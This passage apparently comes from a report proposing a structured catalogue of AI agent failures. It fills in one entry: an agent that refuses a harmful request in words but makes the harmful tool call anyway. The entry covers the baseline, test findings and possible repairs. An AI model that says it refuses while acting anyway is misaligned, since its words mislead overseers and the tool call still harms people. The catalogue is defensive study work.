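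This takes more work than a flat list, and for many entries nobody has run the tests that would fill in every field. "Not tested" is an acceptable value, and it is the right one for most of the cases in *Agents of Chaos*. For the model that refuses in words and acts anyway, the evidence is good enough to complete an entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure mode | The agent refuses a harmful request in text but makes the harmful tool call |
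| Part required | A description of tools in the prompt, and a harness that runs the call |
| Baseline | The same model and request in chat, with no tools shown |
| Relation to the baseline | Amplified: in 2026 tests by Rodríguez and colleagues, all eight models refused less often once they could see tools |
| Possible repairs | Software that blocks forbidden calls; plain-text tool descriptions while the model judges the request; further training by the developer |
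| See also | Excessive agency (OWASP's language-model list); acting against one's own reasoning (MAST) |
| Last checked | October 2026 |
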